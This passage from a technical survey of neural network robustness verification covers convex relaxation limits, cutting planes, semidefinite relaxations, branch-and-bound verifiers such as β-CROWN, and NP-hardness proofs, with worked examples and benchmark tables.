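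Their method applies duality to the original problem with the exact ReLUs, rather than to the triangle relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, for given neuron bounds, the best weights give exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation, so duality saves time but does not tighten the bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

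Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, Fast-Lin and both dual methods, shares this limit. These verifiers all describe each ReLU separately, by the relation between its input z and output h. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains this relation, so no method of this type can give a tighter bound than the triangle with the tightest neuron bounds. In the small network the bounds on z1 and z2 are already exact, and the limit against B is −0.5. Every verifier in the family must therefore return "unknown", although the requirement holds.

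To find out how much this matters in practice, the researchers computed the limit. For each image, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The researchers compared the results with those from projected gradient descent, Wong and Kolter's fast dual method, and Tjeng and colleagues' integer program, run for up to an hour per problem.

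The table shows MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second and third numerical columns come from the integer program.

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Shown to be violated | Not proved: integer program | Not proved: best triangle bound | Not proved: fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
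| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the integer program proved robustness for 86.5 percent of the images, and the best triangle bound did so for only 73.6 percent. At least 12.9 percent of the images are therefore robust, but no verifier in the family can prove it. The extra computation for the best triangle bound gained between 1 and 10 percentage points over the fast dual method.

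A further experiment measured the largest box around an image that each method could prove safe. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the nearest counterexample found by the attack was 1.5 to 5 times as far from the image as the proved distance. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These figures are medians over only ten images, and the attack may miss the nearest counterexample, so part of the gap may come from overestimating the distance to it.

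Networks trained on the dual bound showed much smaller gaps. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier may matter little if training can produce networks that suit the relaxation.

### Constraints that get past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that treat z and h one neuron at a time, over the whole input set. A verifier can avoid it by splitting the problem into cases or by adding information without splitting.

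One option is to relate a neuron's output to the separate inputs that make up z. Anderson and colleagues' inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which closed the gap in the integer program, do this. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds such inequalities into two verification algorithms. The faster one uses propagation and, in tests on a public set of networks, proved more cases than the best possible triangle method.

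Another is to treat several neurons together. In the small network z1 and z2 cannot both be large, since their sum and their difference both lie between −2 and 2. It follows that |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 and hence that

h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

Neither triangle contains this fact, because it concerns both neurons. With it, the margin against B is at least 0.5, which is exact.

A constraint like this is called a cutting plane because it cuts off some relaxed solutions while keeping every solution the real network can produce. The dual method can use it too. Since 2 − h1 − h2 is never negative for the real network, subtracting λ(2 − h1 − h2) from the margin cannot raise it for any λ ≥ 0. The triangles limit h1 + h2 to 3, so for λ up to 1 the lower bound becomes −0.5 + λ. At λ = 0.6 the bound is 0.1, which is positive, so the verifier can stop. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, includes two methods for adding cutting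 planes to bound propagation, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

Useful constraints are hard to find with a reasonable amount of computation, because a layer with hundreds of neurons has an enormous number of possible groups. The earliest multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, considers at most k unstable neurons at a time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) restricts the search further, using joint constraints for only a few neurons, chosen by a heuristic, and ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. How well this works depends on whether the heuristic picks the neurons whose loose bounds prevent the proof.

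A verifier can also use the requirement itself to rule out part of the input region. CROWN's lower bound on the margin against B is 0.5 − x1, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses such linear constraints from bound propagation to shrink the region left to check and tighten the neuron bounds inside it. In the small network, this gives the same redrawn triangles as Planet, which limit B to 2.4, so the margin in the remaining region is at least 0.1. CROWN's bound already makes the margin positive where x1 < 0.5, so the requirement holds.

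### Semidefinite relaxations

Relaxations can also use constraints that are not linear. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly, but the last one contains products of variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. The new variables need not equal the products, but the matrix must be positive semidefinite. This guarantees, among other things, that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when written with the new variables, is never negative.

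For the small network, adding the product conditions of the two neurons and substituting B = h1 + h2 and C = h1 − h2 gives

(B − x1)² + (C − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right side is at most 2, so B − x1 is at most √2, and B is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The derivation uses only products of pairs and the fact that squares are not negative, so it also holds in the relaxation. The margin is therefore at least 0.08, which proves that it is positive in a case where the triangle relaxation fails to do so.

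The matrix in a semidefinite relaxation has an entry for every pair of variables, so 10,000 neurons already mean about 100 million entries. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tries to get the precision of a semidefinite relaxation within bound propagation. It handles ball-shaped input sets, which limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box when it chooses its lines, and so allows for corners that the ball does not contain. For a layer of n ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, the new lines can be tighter by a factor of up to √n, which is 28 for n = 784. The gain is specific to balls, because the ordinary lines are already the tightest possible on the corresponding box.

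Semidefinite relaxations are sometimes exact. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for conditions that guarantee this, but only for a single neuron or a single layer. When the input set is a box, their result for a layer also assumes a diagonal weight matrix, meaning each neuron depends on only one input. Even the small network does not meet this assumption, because both of its neurons combine x1 and x2.

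### Limits of joint constraints

Multi-neuron relaxations can express more functions than the triangle relaxation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one network whose output range a given relaxation finds exactly. For functions of one input, the triangle can do this for every convex piecewise linear function, and multi-neuron relaxations can do it for all piecewise linear functions. Even for a function as simple as the maximum of two inputs, the triangle gives inexact bounds for every ReLU network that computes it.

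Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that joint constraints cannot remove the barrier altogether, however long a verifier works on them. This had been unclear for some years, and experiments could not have settled it, because any verifier that failed might have succeeded with more constraints. The proof therefore assumes that the relaxation has the best possible constraints for each layer, covering all the layer's neurons at once.

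Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer with outputs

- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The network's minimum output is therefore 1. But a convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the output is 0. The constraints on later layers cannot exclude that point, so the lower bound is at most 0.

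The small network does not have this problem because it has only one hidden layer. Its margin is a linear function of the hidden outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. Mao and colleagues show that with more layers the error can be arbitrarily large. This limitation remains even if any fixed number of neighbouring layers are considered together, or if the ReLU is replaced with a sigmoid or tanh.

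They also give two ways to make the bounds exact. One adds carefully designed ReLUs that tighten the relaxation without changing the network's function. The number needed grows only polynomially, and no single-neuron relaxation can achieve the same result. The other divides the input set into convex pieces and bounds each separately. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than the triangle relaxation.

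## Branch and bound: splitting until the bounds decide

Dividing the problem into cases tightens a relaxation, because each case has fewer unstable neurons or narrower ranges for them. Branch and bound divides only where the bound is still too loose. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at the start holds just one, the whole input set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an open case.
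2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in that case.
3. If the bound is positive, close the case.
4. Otherwise, look for an input with a margin of 0 or less. If there is one, stop and report "violated".
5. If the search finds nothing, split the case into two that together cover it, and add both to the list.

When no open case is left, the requirement holds. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

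On the small network with A = 2.5, the triangle relaxation proves the margin against C immediately, so only B needs a search:

| Case | Lower bound against B | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Close |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | Close |

If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 equals z1, but neuron 2 still uses the triangle relaxation. At (1, 1), z2 is 0, so h2 should be 0, but the relaxation allows h2 = 1 together with h1 = 2, and the bound stays at −0.5. Splitting on z2 removes this error.

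The closed cases together cover the whole square. A verdict of "holds" requires a positive bound in every case, because a counterexample could lie in any case that is still open. One real counterexample is enough to disprove the property, so with A = 1.5, the counterexample (1, 1) ends the search before any split.

The order in which the verifier examines open cases matters mainly when the requirement is false. If the requirement is true and the splitting rule is fixed, the verifier has to close the same cases in any order.

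### Earlier solvers as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, which their developers presented as satisfiability solvers, follow this loop. Integer programming follows it too. The integer-programming search settled the small network by solving five linear problems, which form the same tree as the table above with the two neurons swapped.

| Solver | What it splits on | Bounds for an unstable neuron | Search for a counterexample |
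|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | A ReLU that it has repaired too often | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u | Repairs the current values |
| Planet | A neuron chosen by the SAT solver | The triangle | Returns one only once every neuron has a setting |
| Integer programming | A switch with a fractional value | The triangle, in its relaxed form | Tests solutions met during the search |

Reluplex has the loosest of these relaxations. Before any bound tightening, it allows h1 and h2 to both equal 2, which gives −1.5 on the small network.

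The common scheme let Bunel and colleagues change one component at a time. Planet builds its approximation of the network once, whereas their versions recomputed all the neuron bounds after every split. They also tried splitting the input box instead of the neurons. They tested the methods on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using one processor core and a limit of two hours per property. Reluplex solved 149 properties. The best new version, BaBSB, solved 185 within one hour, and it reached 149 in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

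BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. These are prototypes from 2017, and tools that run on graphics processors have since changed the balance between the number of cases and the time per case. The comparison still shows how a verifier with slow bounds can finish first if it needs few enough cases.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

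An input split halves the range of one input. On the small network, halving the range of x1 gives a bound of about 1.17 on the left half, where x1 ≤ 0, and −0.17 on the right. Halving the right half again gives 0.7 and 0.1, so this search also finishes after five bounds. Halving x2 at the start would have given −0.17 on both sides and closed neither half.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, so dividing each range into 16 parts gives about a million boxes, and most searches need far fewer because they can prove the property on much larger boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range once would give about 10^925 boxes. For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons instead. Many neurons are stable and need no splitting, and splitting a few influential ones among the rest can be enough.

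The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected follow this pattern. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. Input splitting keeps every case a box, which fast bound methods can use directly. It also works for any activation function, whereas splitting a sigmoid neuron narrows its range without making it linear.

Splitting on ReLU neurons is complete if the bounding method fully accounts for the splits because, as in Reluplex, only a linear problem remains once every unstable neuron is split.

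Input splitting is complete whenever the smallest margin is not 0, provided the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink and the verifier tests a point in each box. If the smallest margin is positive, all small enough boxes have positive bounds. If it is negative, every input close enough to the minimum is a counterexample, so the tests eventually find one.

At exactly 0 the search may never end. Take one input x in [0, 1] and the margin

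ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x),

which is the distance from x to 1/3. The only counterexample is the tie at 1/3. Repeated halving produces endpoints such as 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, but never 1/3. If the verifier tests only endpoints and midpoints, it never finds the tie, and the interval around 1/3 never gets a positive bound. Neuron splitting creates the cases x ≤ 1/3 and x ≥ 1/3, and an exact linear program finds the tie in either one.

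### Putting a split into bound propagation

A linear program can include a split as an extra constraint, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0. CROWN, which propagates linear bounds back to the input box, cannot include this constraint. It can replace the split neuron's output with 0 or z, but it still minimises over the whole box, including inputs that violate the constraint.

Take the margin

m(x) = 0.5 − x + ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1].

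In the case x ≤ 0 the ReLU outputs 0, so the margin is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. CROWN minimises 0.5 − x over the full range and gets −0.5 at x = 1, an input outside the case. The only neuron is already split, so no further neuron split can improve the bound. (A lower slope of 1 would have proved the requirement without any split, but a larger network often has no such slope.)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case x ≤ 0 the term βx is never positive, so adding it can only lower the margin there. A lower bound on

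0.5 − x + βx = 0.5 + (β − 1)x

over the whole range is therefore also a lower bound on the margin in this case. It equals 0.5 − |β − 1|:

| β | Lower bound in the case x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 |

For a split z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz instead. In a deep network, it inserts each term when the backward pass reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues as in CROWN. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, as with the weights in a dual method, so the verifier can improve the multipliers by gradient ascent and stop early, here at β = 0.6.

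The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the network has another neuron, with input x − 0.5, and the search reaches the case x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Using the same β for both splits adds βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β to the margin. A large enough β therefore makes the bound positive, and the verifier discards the case. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, which is another reason CROWN with neuron splitting is incomplete.

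With the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints and uses the same neuron bounds. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is complete. Completeness depends on finding the best multipliers, but the bounds are sound even when the multipliers are suboptimal.

Tests of the method used three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour time limit. The table gives averages for two of the networks. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next neuron to split.

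| Bounding method and rule | Base network: seconds | Cases | Timeouts | Deep network: seconds | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
| Fast and Complete, without split multipliers | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |

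On the base network, β-CROWN with BaBSR processed more than 2,000 cases per second, while the linear-programming verifier took over two seconds per case. Much of this speed comes from bounding many cases together on a graphics processor. The times for the two older methods come from their own developers, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap.

Even with limited time, splitting often proved more images robust than a tighter relaxation did. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN alone proved 15.8 percent of 1,000 images robust, and PRIMA, a multi-neuron relaxation, proved 59.8 percent. β-CROWN with splitting proved 72.7 percent, close to the upper limit of 73.2 percent set by counterexamples found by attacks. On another MNIST network, a semidefinite verifier proved 43.4 percent of 200 images robust, taking more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5 percent,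 averaging 21 seconds per image.

### Choosing the next split

A poor choice of split never makes a verdict wrong, but it can double the work without improving the bound. Duong, Xu and colleagues give a small example in their paper on neuron stability. Before the split, the lower bound on the difference between the two outputs is −0.0942. Fixing one neuron as off raises the bound to 0.0001, which closes that case. Fixing the same neuron as on leaves the bound almost unchanged at −0.0941, so the search has to continue there.

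The simplest rule for splitting inputs is to halve the longest edge of the box. BaBSB, the best version in Bunel and colleagues' test, instead uses Wong and Kolter's fast dual method to estimate the bounds each possible split would give, and chooses the split with the best estimate. This reduced the number of cases about tenfold on a subset of 20 ACAS Xu properties. Without this method of choosing splits, input splitting was only slightly better than neuron splitting.

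BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these estimates only to pick a few candidates. It then computes actual bounds for the cases each split would produce, and chooses the candidate with the largest improvement. In the table above, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the number of cases by 59 percent on the base network and by 80 percent on the deep one. The time fell by 48 percent on the base network but only 7 percent on the deep one, where the search was already short and the extra bound calculations took up a larger share of the time.

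Researchers have also trained graph neural networks to choose the splits. The learned rule does not need to be proved correct, because the verifier uses only the bounds to determine when a case is closed.

### Cutting planes from closed cases

Closed cases contain information that the verifier can use elsewhere in the tree. Suppose it has closed the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. With the switches d1, d2 and d3 from integer programming, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

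d1 + (1 − d2) + d3 ≤ 2.

The cut is a learned clause written as a linear inequality. A SAT solver can use the clause only after fixing some of the neurons, but the inequality also restricts fractional values of the switches, which tightens the relaxation in other open cases. The cut may exclude inputs that the network can receive, but only inputs already proved safe. It is therefore valid for deciding whether the requirement holds, but not for describing everything the network can do.

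BICCOS derives such cuts from closed cases and tries to strengthen them by leaving out neurons that the proof did not need. If neuron 2 was irrelevant in the example, the cut becomes d1 + d3 ≤ 1, which excludes twice as many combinations. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split, and can also use cuts from an integer-programming solver.

More cuts mean more multipliers to optimise for every case, so a verifier has to choose which cuts to use. *Clip-and-Verify* also points out that cuts mainly improve the bound at the last layer and cannot efficiently tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, which are another source of error.

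### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the cases

Recomputing every hidden bound after each split worked for the small networks of 2017, but it takes too long for large ones. Existing implementations therefore usually compute these bounds once at the start and keep them throughout the search. *Clip-and-Verify* updates them using linear constraints that the search already produces from the splits and the bound on the margin.

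Its relaxed clipping finds the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying a constraint. In the example for β-CROWN, the split x ≤ 0 shrinks the range of x from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0], and the bound becomes 0.5 without a multiplier. On the small network, clipping to x1 ≥ 0.5 already proved the requirement, so the tree of five cases is reduced to its root.

For one constraint, a simple formula gives the new limits in time proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all the neurons on the smaller box, without propagating them through the network again. In an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with up to 10 seconds for a full propagation.

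However, a box can be too crude. In the case z1 ≤ 0 of the small network, the allowed inputs form the triangle x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which covers half the square, but the smallest box around it is still the whole square. Complete clipping bounds each neuron over the triangle itself. For example, the input x1 + 0.5·x2 to a further neuron would reach 1.5 over the square but only 0.5 over the triangle, at (1, −1).

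To find this limit, the method again uses a multiplier and maximises

x1 + 0.5·x2 − β(x1 + x2)

over the square. The maximum is |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|, which bends only where the weight of x1 or x2 becomes zero, at β = 1 and β = 0.5. The smallest upper bound must lie at one of these bends or at β = 0, so the verifier can find it by sorting the bends, with no gradient search. For several constraints it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one test, a round of this procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had a similar average error, 0.0007 compared with 0.00085.

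Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96 percent on the most favourable instances. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who added clipping to their tool in 2025, report a smaller gain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It cut both the problem size and the total running time by over 50 percent when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

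### Skipping cases along a path

Most verifiers compute a bound after every split, even when the case is obviously far from closing. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to skip these intermediate bounds in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. Along a path down the tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive, at a depth the paper calls the verdict boundary.

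One version of the method, BMiner-E, makes jumps of increasing length until it reaches a case with a positive bound, then finds the boundary by binary search. BMiner-G estimates the boundary from how fast the bound has risen. Suppose the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after four splits. At that rate it would reach 0 after 16 splits, so the verifier makes the next 12 together and then computes a bound. If that bound is still negative, the verifier estimates again. If it is positive, the verifier looks for a shallower case whose bound is also positive.

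The path covers only one combination of neuron settings, so the verifier must return to everything it skipped. After closing the case "1 on, 2 off, 3 on", three cases remain:

- neuron 1 off
- neuron 1 on and neuron 2 on
- neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off and neuron 3 off.

Together with the closed case, these cover every possibility, so the jumps do not affect soundness.

The bound can fall after a split, because α-CROWN searches for new slopes in each case and may find worse ones. On four of the five networks tested, 97 to 99 percent of the paths had no drops. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, only 72 percent had none. The drops were mostly local, and a wrong estimate only wastes time.

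Ren and colleagues tested on 500 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. BMiner-G took 17 to 29 percent less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. Its best result was 44.7 percent less time and its worst was 16.7 percent more. BMiner-E saved only about 4 percent on average. The gains came mainly from long paths, since a path with only a few splits leaves little to skip.

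BMiner-G proved 373 requirements and α,β-CROWN proved 364. The tests ran on a machine with eight processor cores, and Ren and colleagues leave parallel processing on a graphics processor (GPU) to future work. α,β-CROWN normally bounds many cases at once on a GPU, where skipping some of them may save less time.

### Looking for violations in parallel

If the requirement is false, a case that contains a counterexample can never get a positive bound. A verifier that only splits and bounds, such as Planet, must keep splitting that case until the relaxation happens to produce a real counterexample, which may mean splitting every unstable neuron. This is why step 4 of the loop matters so much.

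Bunel and colleagues' versions test random points in each case, but an adversarial attack usually finds a violation sooner. Suppose A = 1.5 on the small network and the attack starts at (0.5, 0), where B = 1. B rises twice as fast as x1, so the attack increases x1 and reaches a violation at (1, 0), where B = 2 and exceeds A.

The attack needs no information from the tree, so it can run alongside the proof search. Agate, one of the entrants described by Ladner and colleagues, runs an attack in parallel with interval bounds and input splitting. Whichever search reaches a verdict first can stop the other.

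The two searches share the available computing time, and tools divide it differently. Ren and colleagues also tested Oliva, which steers its tree search towards cases likely to contain a violation. On the same 500 problems, Oliva found 44 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 7 and BMiner-G found 12. But Oliva proved only 284 requirements, 80 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

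## Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Every complete verifier described so far may have to split on all the unstable neurons. Complexity theory explains why nobody has found a method that always avoids this. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known.

### NP, coNP and 3-SAT

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, a conjecture written P ≠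 NP.

The standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula in which each clause has three literals (variables or negated variables). A satisfying assignment is a certificate for "yes", but no known kind of certificate for "no" is always short.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that the counterexample is the certificate, since one can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument, because an input consists of real numbers and the proof does not limit how many digits they need. Their own certificate records whether each ReLU is on or off. Fixing these settings turns the query into a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. This closes the gap because a solvable linear program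 with rational coefficients always has a solution with a limited number of digits. For the small network with A = 1.5, the certificate "both on" leaves the constraints x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and 2·x1 ≥ 1.5 on the square, and (0.75, 0) satisfies them.

Sälzer and Lange note that deciding whether the requirement holds is coNP-complete. A counterexample is therefore short and easy to check, but a proof that the requirement holds may be very long. If every true requirement had a short, checkable proof, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. The closed cases of a branch-and-bound search form a proof, but there may be exponentially many of them.

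### Turning a formula into a classifier

To prove that finding counterexamples is NP-hard, we translate any 3-SAT formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The derivation below uses Katz and colleagues' clause gadget and their idea of building the formula from ReLU gadgets.

Give each Boolean variable an input x_i in [0, 1], where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal then has the value x_i, or 1 − x_i if it is negated. Remove repeated literals and any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, so that the literals in each clause belong to different variables. Define the penalty p(x) as the sum of

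- ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals), for every clause
- ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(2x_i − 1), for every variable.

When all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause term is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The variable term t_i is the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is x_i when x_i ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x_i otherwise. Neither term is negative anywhere on the box.

If the formula is satisfiable, every clause term and every variable term is 0 at a satisfying assignment, so the minimum of p is 0.

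Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. Take any x in the box and round each x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1 (0.5 can go either way). The rounded point is an assignment, so it makes some clause false, and all three literals of that clause are 0 there. Rounding moved each x_i by t_i, so the three literals have the values t_a, t_b and t_c at x. The clause term at x is therefore at least 1 − t_a − t_b − t_c. The variable terms for the same three variables add t_a + t_b + t_c, and every other term in p is at least 0. Hence p(x) ≥ 1.

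Suppose the required class has the logit p(x) and its only rival has the constant logit 0.5. The smallest margin is −0.5 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.5 if it is not. A verifier that can decide the sign of this margin can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, and ties don't matter because the smallest margin is never zero. Any counterexample has p(x) ≤ 0.5, so rounding it gives a satisfying assignment.

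The same calculation works for clauses of two literals, which makes a two-variable example possible. (Formulas with two literals per clause are easy to solve by other means.) The formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is true when exactly one of a and b is true. Its penalty is

ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + t1 + t2.

Adding the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)" makes the formula unsatisfiable and adds ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) to the penalty. The margins, after subtracting 0.5, are:

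| Input | Margin with two clauses | Margin with four clauses |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The point (0.9, 0.2) is a counterexample for the first formula, and it rounds to the solution (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.5), every clause term is 0 for both formulas. Without the variable terms, the margin there would be −0.5, so the unsatisfiable formula would appear to have a solution.

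The original proof by Katz and colleagues has this problem. To keep each input near 0 or 1, they require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange show that every x in [0, 1] meets this requirement when ε is at most 0.5. With all inputs at 0.5, every three-literal clause counts as satisfied, so every formula would count as satisfiable under the construction as printed. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later journal version. Sälzer and Lange's repair uses |x − 0.5| − 0.5, which equals −t_i on the box and is 0 only at 0 and 1. Their one-layer network computes v/2 − p(x) for a formula with v variables. They test whether the output equals v/2 exactly, and the rounding argument above adds a gap, so the test need not be exact.

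Networks built from formulas can also test verifiers, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists a benchmark called sat-relu.

### Hardness in very simple networks

The network above has one hidden layer, so even shallow networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange studied other restrictions and found that most don't make the problem easy. Finding a counterexample remains NP-hard if the weights and biases can take only three values (zero, one negative number and one positive number). It also remains NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight, provided the network may also contain neurons without an activation function.

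*Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that exact verification is hard in the worst case even for networks with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer, when the number of layers is unlimited.

The network reads a whole assignment from the base-4 digits of one number x, where 1 stands for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. In the base-4 code, a gap separates numbers starting with 1 from numbers starting with 3, and the network's output can change gradually across it. Because x can be any real number, including one that encodes no assignment,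 a subnetwork two neurons wide computes an error that is 0 only close to the 2^n valid codes. Further layers extract the digits and check the clauses one after another.

A network with one neuron per layer can only compute a monotonic function, and verifying it takes polynomial time. The complexity of verifying networks with two or three neurons per layer is unknown when inputs can take any value in the interval.

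### Approximate answers

Approximating the minimum of p, which would be enough for many purposes, can be as hard as computing it exactly. The minimum is either 0 or at least 1, so an algorithm accurate to within any constant factor could tell the two cases apart. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for the maximum of a network's output.

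Allowing a fixed absolute error in the smallest margin does not help either. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 makes the smallest margin −500 or at least 500, so an estimate that is off by 499 still has the right sign. If P ≠ NP, any bound that a verifier can compute in polynomial time, including one from a relaxation, must therefore be arbitrarily far from the true minimum on some networks.

The distance from a given input to the nearest misclassified one is also hard to estimate. Let x0 be the centre of the box, where every coordinate is 0.5. We can add a layer in front of the formula network that clips each input to [0, 1], using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and then subtract ReLU(x1 − 1,000) from the margin. If the formula is satisfiable, some counterexample differs from x0 by at most 0.5 in each coordinate. If it is unsatisfiable, the margin stays at 0.5 or more until x1 exceeds 1,000. Knowing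 the distance from x0 to within a factor of 40 would therefore be enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number gives the same result for any larger factor.

### Few inputs or few unstable neurons

Verification becomes tractable when the network has few inputs and few layers. In a first layer with two inputs, each neuron switches between on and off along a line. The verifier needs only one linear program for each region these lines create, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. The small network's two neurons give four regions, the same as the number of on and off combinations. Ten neurons would give at most 56 regions, compared with 1,024 combinations, and 300 would give at most 45,151, compared with about 10^90.

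Froese and colleagues extend this count to deeper networks by dividing the regions again at each layer. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the running time is n^(h·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. This is polynomial for fixed d and h, but the exponent grows quickly. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so n^(h·d) is 50^30, or about 10^51.

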